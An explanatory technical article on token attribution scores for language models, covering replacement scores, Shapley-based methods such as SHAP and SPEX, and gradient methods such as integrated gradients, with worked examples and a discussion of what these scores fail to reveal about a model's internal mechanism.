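# Token attribution scores: why they can be computed for any language model and what they leave hidden about its mechanism

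## Models, tokens and what an attribution score is

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining a language model's output. Each method gives every input token (a word or part of a word) a score meant to express how much it contributed to a particular output. Developers use these scores to debug a model by finding out why it produced one word and not another, and to check whether it relies on something it should ignore, such as words that reveal a person's sex or ethnicity. The two main groups of methods are based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, and on gradients, the rates at which an output changes as the input changes. Both work on almost any language model because they require its inputs and outputs but very little information about the steps in between.

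### From tokens to probabilities

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an illustration in which a model follows "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. To produce a longer text, the program picks one of these words, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The units are actually tokens, which mostly coincide with words in English. But the German word "Energieinhalt" is three tokens in one of the textbook's examples, so an attribution method would give it three scores.

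Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a large table and combines with information about the token's position. In the original 2017 transformer, the list had 512 entries. Each position in the text has its own list, and the model's layers add to the numbers in it one after another.

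A layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a small feedforward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head carries information from one position to another. For each position, it computes three shorter lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The MLP transforms the list at each position separately. Interpretability researchers call heads, MLPs and whole layers "components".

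MLPs never mix positions, so an early token can affect a prediction at the end of the text only through attention heads. The effect may pass through one head directly, or through a chain of heads in successive layers with MLPs altering the information along the way. A model with 12 layers of 8 heads, small by present standards, has 96 heads and 12 MLPs that can take part. GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020.

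After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by another table to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), where uᵢ is the logit of token i. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 9, 8 and 7, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect the result.

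### The general form of a token score

An attribution method takes a model f, an input x, a target output and a reference input, and returns one number per token. The target output is the single number to be explained, such as the logit of "Paris". The reference input stands for the absence of the tokens. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method about as generally, as any function from a model, a reference distribution and an example to a table of numbers, with a row for each input feature and a column for each output that could be the target.

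The reference input is the least obvious of the four. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify it by how people assign blame to a cause, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, a black image is a fairly natural reference. Text has no such obvious candidate, and practice varies. Some researchers set the embedding to zero, some delete the token, and others substitute a padding token, the filler that programs use to bring texts to equal length.

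The simplest score of this type is the drop in the target output when one token is replaced. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines input attribution this way. The score of token i is the logit on the full input minus the logit on the same input with token i replaced. The following table shows these scores for the prompt "The capital of France is", with the logit of "Paris" as the target output and a padding token as the replacement. The numbers are invented. The logit on the full prompt is 9.0.

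| Token replaced | Logit of "Paris" afterwards | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| capital | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| of | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| France | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| is | 9.3 | −0.3 |

The score of 6.0 for "France" means that the logit of "Paris" falls by 6.0 when a padding token replaces "France" and the other four tokens stay the same. Replacing "capital" instead lowers the logit by 2.5. Replacing either "The" or "of" alone makes almost no difference. The negative score for "is" means that the logit rises slightly when that word is replaced.

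Each of these statements describes a comparison, and a different comparison would give a different number. Replacing "France" with "Italy" instead of a padding token might lower the logit of "Paris" to 1.0, which would give a score of 8.0. Neither score is the correct one, because the padding token compares the prompt with one that has a gap in it, while "Italy" compares it with one about another country.

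The choice of target output matters just as much. In the toy vocabulary, "Paris" starts with a logit of 9 and a probability of 0.67. If replacing "France" lowers the logit of "Paris" by 6 and leaves the other two logits unchanged, the probability of "Paris" drops to about 0.005. If the replacement lowers all three logits by 6, the probability does not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. "France" has a score of 6.0 in both cases when the target is the logit, but when the target is the probability its score is 0.66 in the first case and zero in the second. Researchers can also choose other targets. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute scores for a model's whole distribution over next tokens and for its uncertainty, as well as for individual logits.

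The scores in the table, which come from replacing one word at a time, add up to 8.5. But suppose the logit of "Paris" is 2.0 when padding tokens replace all five words at once. The total change is then only 7.0. The scores add up to more than this because the effects of "capital" and "France" depend on each other. Removing either word also removes part of the other's contribution, so the table counts that part twice. Shapley values and integrated gradients are defined so that the scores add up to exactly 7.0, though the two methods divide it among the words differently.

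Published scores have often been rescaled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which compares several ways of scoring tokens, divides each score by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores for that input. In the table this sum is 9.1, so "France" gets 0.66. Rescaling makes scores from different methods easier to compare, but the result is a share of the total rather than a change in the logit. If every score for a prompt were a hundred times smaller, "France" would still get 0.66.

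There are other attribution methods besides Shapley-based and gradient-based ones. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) sorts the methods into four families: those that perturb the input, those that fit a simple surrogate model to the original's behaviour, those that use gradients, and those that decompose the output by passing it backwards through the network. The last family needs rules for the network's individual operations, so it depends more on a model's internal design than the others do.

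### Local and global importance

All of the scores above are local, meaning they concern one output on one input. A global measure concerns a feature's effect across a population of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues mention the example of a watermark on an X-ray. Whether the watermark affects a model's estimate that the patient has a disease is a local question when asked about one patient's scan and a global one when asked about all the scans from a hospital.

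Local scores do not carry over from one input to the next. In the prompt "France borders Spain, whose capital is", with "Madrid" as the target, the token "France" might well have a score of −0.5, since it pulls the prediction towards the wrong city. Averaging this with the earlier 6.0 gives 2.75, which describes neither prompt. Averages over thousands of prompts can show a model's general behaviour, but the score of 6.0 for "France" applies only to one prediction from one five-token prompt.

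(There is a second use of "local" in the literature, for methods that consider only very small changes around an input. A score can be local in the first sense and not in the second. Replacing a whole word is a large change.)

### What a token score is not

Several other things go by the name of explanation and are easy to confuse with token scores.

- An attention weight is a number inside one head of one layer, which sets how much of one position's value enters the average at another position.
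- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to see whether they can recover some piece of information from them, and it can succeed even if, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the model makes no use of that information.
- Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour to examples in the data that shaped it, not to the words of the current prompt.
- A model's own account of its reasons is more generated text, and nothing in standard training guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.

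Attention weights are nevertheless sometimes used as attribution scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* averages the attention that each token receives from the others and treats the result as a token score, alongside scores from replacement and from integrated gradients. This gives one number per token, as an attribution method should, but the number comes from inside the model and involves no comparison with a reference input.

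Component attribution scores how much a given head, neuron or layer contributed to the output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the attribution of outputs to input features, to training data and to components relies on the same techniques, mainly perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. That seems right about the mathematics, but each kind of attribution scores a different thing. A score for the word "France" doesn't measure how much any of the heads that carry information about France contributed.

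### Mechanism

The mechanism of a model is the set of internal states and steps by which it turns an input into an output. Two devices can have different mechanisms and give the same answers. For example, a pocket calculator might add digit by digit, while a printed table lists all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. To add 47 and 38, the calculator adds 7 and 8, keeps the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 85. A person using the table finds row 47 and column 38 and reads off 85. The two methods agree on every sum in the table, so nobody could tell from the questions and answers alone which one was used.

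The calculator and the table make different errors when something inside them changes. If the calculator's carry fails, 47 + 38 gives 75 instead of 85, but 42 + 35 still gives 77 because it needs no carry. The table has no carry to fail, and a misprint in one cell makes only that sum wrong.

Aaron Mueller, a computer scientist at Boston University, makes a related point about language in his lecture slides *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026). The slides present a model that appears to understand sentiment, labeling "The movie was great" as positive and "I hated it" as negative. They then reveal that it uses a short list of keywords: "great", "good" and "love" lead to the label positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" lead to negative, and everything else counts as positive. More testing would help here, unlike in the calculator example, because the list labels "not good"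 as positive and a single such sentence would expose it. Testing more inputs can therefore remove some uncertainty about a model's mechanism, but some would remain even after testing every input.

The example of the failed carry depends on the distinction between experiments that intervene on an input and experiments that intervene on an internal state. An intervention on an input changes the text, for example by replacing "France" with a padding token, and then runs the model as usual. If the text stays the same but the experimenter changes something the model computes along the way, such as the output of one attention head, the intervention is on an internal state. A widely used example is activation patching, which replaces a component's value with the value it had on a different input.

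Token scores belong with the first kind of experiment, but people often present them as answers to questions about the second. ILLC's *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam's logic and language institute, highlights the important words in a film review to explain how a model predicted that the review was positive. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group at Northeastern University, makes the more cautious claim that attribution shows what the model used, and leaves the internal processing to other methods. Even "used" may be too strong a word for a difference between two outputs.

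## How Shapley-based token scores are computed

Shapley values avoid the double counting in the France example by averaging how much a token adds to every possible set of other tokens. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953) as a way for the players of a cooperative game to share what they earn together. Several researchers later applied it to machine learning. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

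### Players, coalitions and the value function

When the rule is applied to text, the players are the n tokens of the input, and a coalition S is any subset of them. The value function v gives the target output when only the tokens in S are present. So v(N) is the output on the full input N, and v(∅) is the output with every token removed. Token i's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the output when i joins it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all coalitions that do not contain it:

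φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorial factor is the fraction of all n! token orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i. Token i's score is therefore how much the output changes when token i is added, averaged over all orders in which the tokens can be added one at a time.

Shapley proved that only this rule has all of the following properties:

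- Efficiency means that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry means that two tokens with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- The null-player property gives a score of zero to a token that never changes the output.
- Linearity means that if one target output is the sum of two others, each token's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two.

Linearity lets us compare outputs. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) had a language model classify the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" by industry, with "AI" and "lending" as the two players. They report the probabilities for all four coalitions.

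| Words present | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

"AI" scores 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance, while "lending" scores −0.22 for technology and 0.48 for finance. Subtracting each token's finance score from its technology score shows how much it pushed the model towards technology rather than finance. This gives about 0.86 for "AI" and −0.70 for "lending", and requires no further runs of the model.

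The case for Shapley values rests largely on this list of properties, parts of which critics have questioned. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that linearity is less well justified than the rest, citing a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Lundberg and Lee use a different list, whose central property, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. They claim that this list implies symmetry, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. If a model multiplies three inputs, a method that always adds them in the same order gives the third practically the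 whole score, although the three are interchangeable. This method still satisfies every property on Lundberg and Lee's list, so symmetry has to be assumed separately.

### An example with two words

Suppose that a model classifies the review "not bad" and gives these (invented) probabilities that it is positive.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
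| "bad" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.7 |

The two tokens can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.1, and "bad" then adds 0.3. If "bad" comes first, it changes the probability by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives "not" a score of +0.25 and "bad" a score of −0.05. The scores add up to 0.20, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5, as efficiency requires.

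The score of −0.05 for "bad" is the average of −0.4 and +0.3, and it is close to neither. Deleting "bad" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.7 to 0.4, but a person who saw only the score would probably conclude that deleting it would raise the probability a little.

If the effects of the two words simply added up, −0.1 and −0.4 would take the probability from 0.5 to zero. It is actually 0.7, so the interaction is also 0.7 (0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5). The Shapley formula gives half of this to each word, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.35 = +0.25 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05. The interaction cannot be recovered from these scores. A second model would have the same scores and no interaction if its probability were 0.75 for "not" alone, 0.45 for "bad" alone, and the same as before for neither and both. In that model, deleting "bad" does raise the output by 0.05.

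Real classifiers show the same dependence. Chen and Guo scored each word in "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" for its effect on the output of FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. "Strong" got 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", the score of "earnings" rose to 0.34. They attribute this to an interaction between the two words, since "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable.

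In longer inputs, the formula divides each interaction equally among the tokens involved, so three tokens get a third each. Kumar and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that multiplies independent inputs which each average zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is much larger than the rest. This is a defensible way to divide credit, because the expected product is zero if any input is missing. But the equal scores don't help identify which input to change.

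### Choices that fix the number

The axioms apply to the value function v, which researchers have to build from the model. Sundararajan and Najmi list many ways researchers have done this, with very different results. They conclude that the uniqueness proof settles little in practice, because the Shapley value is unique only once v has been chosen.

One decision is what counts as a player. Chen and Guo score whole phrases and leave out "the company reported", which they expect to carry no sentiment. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It scores the question's tokens and groups of image patches, and keeps the answer instructions in place throughout. Such decisions change the scores of the other players. Suppose a review contains "superb" twice and "moving" once, and a logit rises by 6 if at least one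 of the three is present. If each occurrence is a player, each gets 2, so "superb" gets 4 in total. If each distinct word is a player, "superb" and "moving" get 3 each. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version of this for duplicated features, and warn that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason alone.

Another decision is the removal operator. The main options are:

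- deleting the token and closing the gap, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, do with the items in a list of symptoms;
- putting a mask token, a standard placeholder, in its position;
- substituting neutral text, as Chen and Guo do when they replace "earnings" with "financial statement";
- leaving the token where it is but blocking attention to it, which is the method of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues;
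- substituting material drawn at random from other inputs and averaging the outputs.

The scores also depend on the target output, as the opposite signs of "lending" for technology and finance show. When the output is a whole passage, researchers must reduce it to one number. Naudot and colleagues measure how similar the model's answer is to the original when some of the input is missing. Others use the probability that the model assigns to the original answer given the reduced input.

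### Independent or conditional replacements

Researchers also disagree about whether random replacements for absent tokens should depend on the tokens that are present. Suppose "San" is present and the next token is absent. A conditional value function draws the replacement from tokens that tend to follow "San", such as "Francisco" or "Diego". An independent value function draws it without regard to "San" and may well pick "of". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, but their software approximates it with the independent version because the conditional one is hard to compute.

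Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. Their premise is that a program's inputs cause its output, however those features are related in the outside world. The effect of one input is what happens when somebody sets it to a value, and setting one input does not change the others. The absent features should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, regardless of the values of the features present.

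One example is a program that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must add up to 0.5. Under the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so knowing either input raises the expected output to 1. Each input therefore gets 0.25, even though the program never uses x₂. Under the independent version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets zero.

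Sundararajan and Najmi had found the same fault through the axioms. A feature that the model does not use can still affect a conditional v, so the null-player property no longer guarantees it a score of zero. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven. The conditional version also needs a lot of data. If no other example shares any feature value with the input, all features get equal scores, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take the values of absent features from one fixed reference input. They call this method Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only one to satisfy a longer list of axioms. Replacing each absent token with a mask token is a version of this method.

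The two papers disagree about symmetry. If a model adds two inputs that both equal 2, averaging over random replacements can still give them different scores when their averages in the data differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output, which seems right if the purpose is to explain why the output differs from its average.

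Kumar and colleagues accept neither side and call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional scores require a second model of how the features are related, and the scores depend on that model. Independent replacement runs the model on combinations of features absent from its training data. They also note that conditional scores could be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model tracks race through another feature, even if race is not an input.

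The auditor's question is reasonable, but it is about what a feature reveals, which depends on the data as much as on the model. For claims about what a language model does with a token, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a conditional score can credit a token that the model ignores.

### Cost, regression and sampling

Computing exact scores requires one model run for each coalition, and an input of n tokens has 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 32 runs for five tokens, about a million for 20 and about 10³⁰ for 100, so exact computation is infeasible for most prompts.

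The simplest remedy is to average over a few hundred random orders instead of all of them. For each order, the program adds the tokens one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. These changes add up to v(N) − v(∅) in every order, so the tokens' averages do too.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the additive formula v(∅) + Σφᵢ, with the sum running over the tokens present, that comes closest to the model's outputs across coalitions. The squared error for a coalition of size s has the weight

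π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With five tokens, the weight is 0.2 for coalitions of one or four tokens and 0.067 for those of two or three. For the empty and the full coalition it is infinite, which forces the formula to be exact there. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting φᵢ are the Shapley values. In practice the program fits them to a sample of coalitions, and Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs than estimating each score separately. An accurate result can still take thousands of runs per input, according to Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who trained a separate network to predict the scores instead.

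The regression also shows how much an additive summary can miss. For "not bad", the fitted formula predicts 0.75 for "not" alone, where the true value is 0.4, and 0.45 for "bad" alone, where the true value is 0.1. Both predictions are 0.35 too high, which is half of the interaction.

### Random answers and the sliding-window shortcut

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and v(S) is no longer a fixed number. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks efficiency. In the sum of all tokens' Shapley values, the value of every coalition between the empty and the full one is added and subtracted equally, so it cancels out. If the program runs the model afresh each time it needs a coalition's value, the results differ and no longer cancel exactly. In the "not bad" example, suppose the value for "not" alone is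 0.44 when computing the score of "not", but 0.36 when computing the score of "bad". The scores become 0.27 and −0.03, which add up to 0.24 instead of 0.20.

Caching solves this by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it, so the terms cancel again. It also reduces the number of runs, from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten tokens. However, Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching may lead users to think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several answers per coalition makes the scores steadier but does not restore exact efficiency. These problems do not arise when the target output is a logit or probability read directly from the model, because it is computed before any random choice.

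One shortcut for long inputs is to slide a window of neighboring tokens along the text and compute Shapley values inside the window while keeping all tokens outside it present. Each token's score is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. With 100 tokens and a window of three, this takes at most 784 runs of the model.

They show with a game of four tokens that the shortcut violates two of the axioms. The game's value is 1 if only a and b or only b and c are present, 2 if all four tokens are, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the exact scores with those from a window of two.

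| Token | Exact Shapley value | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 3.25 |

In the window with a and b, tokens c and d stay present, so the value is 2 with both a and b and 0 otherwise, and each gets 1. The same happens with b and c. In the last window the value is already 1 before c or d arrives, which leaves a gain of only 1 for them to share. The total is therefore 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get different scores although they are interchangeable in the game. (The published proof has 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, because it leaves out the tokens outside the window, while the algorithm keeps them in. Both versions violate efficiency and symmetry.)

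In a small experiment with lists of four to ten symptoms, Naudot and colleagues found that a window of three approximated the full Shapley calculation better than removing one symptom at a time, but less well than caching.

### Scoring interactions directly

Some methods report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the tokens. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the scores don't show that the positive meaning comes from the pair. Earlier methods for scoring interactions examined every combination up to a chosen size, which limited them to about 20 words or other features.

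SPEX uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the value function as a sum with one term for each subset of words. A term changes sign whenever one of its words is added. For "not bad", the constant term is 0.425, and the coefficients are −0.125 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.175 for the pair, which has the largest of the three. These four numbers reproduce all four probabilities exactly. A long text has too many subsets to check, but Kang and colleagues found that nearly all coefficients are close to zero. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, which lets it find the large coefficients without searching the rest. It works with about 1,000 features.

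Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by predicting the model's output for randomly masked inputs, where it did up to 20% better than single-feature methods. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini answered a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. It answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among those two occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have fitted the familiar version too closely, which is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't establish it.

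SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features, and it can fail when many interactions matter at once. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) continues this line of research.

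Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP scores can predict outputs on randomly masked inputs worse than always guessing the average output. This is true of the "not bad" scores, whose R² (the share of the variation they predict) is −0.31. Even the best possible additive formula reaches only 0.35. A full list of interactions cannot be recovered from the Shapley values calculated from it.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) argues more generally against additive summaries of transformers. An attention head computes a weighted average, so a new token reduces the weight of the others. Suppose a single head assigns the value 4 to "great" and weights all tokens equally. Its output for "great great" is still 4, whereas an additive formula would predict 8. The paper's alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value and an importance that sets its weight in the average. On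 synthetic data, SLALOM described transformers' outputs more accurately than an additive model with 15 times as many parameters. However, it would fail on "not bad". The two words give 0.4 and 0.1 on their own, so their average must lie between those numbers, but the model's output for the pair is 0.7.

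## How gradient-based token scores are computed

Gradient-based methods use calculus instead of the many model runs that a Shapley value requires. They treat the target output as a function of the numbers in the token embeddings and compute how fast it changes as those numbers change. They use embeddings because a program can change the embedding of "France" by one percent, but not the word itself.

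### From a gradient to a score

The embedding xₜ of token t is a list of d numbers, and so is ∇ₜf, the gradient of the target output f with respect to xₜ. Each number in the gradient is a partial derivative, the rate at which f changes when the corresponding number in the embedding changes and everything else stays fixed. Programs compute gradients by backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. After a forward run, the program works backwards from the output and applies the chain rule to each operation. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token in the input.

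Researchers then have to reduce the d numbers to one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the usual ways: the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the length of the list as a vector), the mean, and the dot product with the embedding. The last is called gradient times input:

(gradient × input)ₜ = xₜ · ∇ₜf = Σᵢ xₜᵢ × ∂f/∂xₜᵢ

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (2, −1), and the gradient is (0.5, 3). The gradient's L1 norm is 3.5, its L2 norm is about 3.04 and its mean is 1.75. The dot product of the embedding and the gradient is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 = −2.

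A norm measures sensitivity. Liu and colleagues prove that the L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the output. The dot product has a sign. It estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output kept changing at its present rate. For a linear model the estimate is exact. (Attribution patching uses the same kind of estimate for internal states.)

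A method's name doesn't always show which version a paper used. To compute their "Input × Gradient" scores, Liu and colleagues multiply the two lists entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the result. In the example, this gives 3.16 instead of −2.

The reduction also matters when the target is a difference between two logits, such as "has" minus "have", a type of target that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. With the dot product, a token's score for the difference is its score for "has" minus its score for "have". This is not generally true of norms. If the gradients for the two logits are (3, 0) and (0, 3), each has an L1 norm of 3, but the gradient for the difference has an L1 norm of 6, not 0.

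### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes the function only at the input itself, where the function may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Moving from a reference input of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

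This is called saturation, and softmax causes it in language models. The derivative of a token's probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.22 when p is 0.67 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p, which also approaches 0 as p approaches 1. Using the logit as the target avoids this flat region, but not any inside the network.

One partial remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. It helps in the example only if the noise sometimes carries x below 1. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x:

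IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the reference to the input, which in the example is from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In text, a token's score is the sum of IGᵢ over the d numbers in its embedding.

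In practice the program averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. If it treats the corner at x = 1 as flat, the example gives 0.9 with 20 points and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output, and using more points if the two are not close.

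### Why the scores add up

This check works because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a short derivation:

1. Let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Then g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x).
2. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point.
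3. The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), or f(x) − f(x′).
4. Integrating the sum in step 2 term by term gives ΣᵢIGᵢ, which must therefore equal f(x) − f(x′).

The derivation requires the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the function max(x₁, x₂) does not meet this condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its partial derivatives do not exist where x₁ = x₂, which is true at every point on this line.

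In the "not bad" classifier, suppose that factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, scale the embeddings of "not" and "bad", and that the probability of "positive" is 0.5 − 0.1a − 0.4b + 0.7ab. This formula reproduces the four probabilities given earlier. When both factors are 1, gradient times input gives "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.3. These scores add up to 0.9, although the probability is only 0.2 higher than when both factors are 0. Integrated gradients gives 0.25 and −0.05, the same as the Shapley values, and these add up to 0.2, as completeness requires.

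Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the formula is linear in each factor separately. They differ for the function min(x₁, x₂) when the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first input the whole score of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

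Any smooth path from the reference to the input gives scores that add up to the correct total, but the individual scores may differ from path to path. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because, they claimed, it is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs. Other researchers later found counterexamples to this claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired it by considering only paths on which no input reverses direction and requiring that the scores not depend on the inputs' units.

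### Paths between tokens

Every point on the path from a black image to a photograph is a darker version of the photograph, but the points between a reference embedding and the embedding of "France" correspond to no token. The model still computes outputs for these points, although it was not trained on such inputs, and integrated gradients gives equal weight to its behavior there and its behavior near the real text.

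The score also depends on the choice of reference. In the saturation example, a reference of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5 and a reference of 1 gives 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. They concede that this isn't a valid input, but argue that zero is a natural choice because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses the embedding of the padding token. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary language models never learn to treat either of these as missing information. They use a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask embedding comes to represent an unknown word. This is a good reason to use the mask as the reference. They also claim that training covered the states along the path, which seems too strong,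 since those states blend the embeddings of the mask and a word, while training uses one or the other.

Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the path from zero embeddings in Llama 3.2. At α = 0.01, where all the token embeddings are nearly identical, the gradients are concentrated on the first few positions and are large enough to dominate the integral. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. In one prompt, the plain gradient attributed the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave disproportionate scores to the opening tokens. However, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token scores to decide how to steer a model's behavior, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

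### Whole answers and computing cost

A generated answer usually has several tokens, and the simplest target that covers them all is the log-probability of the whole answer. This is the sum of each answer token's log-probability given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. *ABLE* (2026) applies gradient times input to this sum. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass gives the same scores as computing scores for each answer token separately and adding them up.

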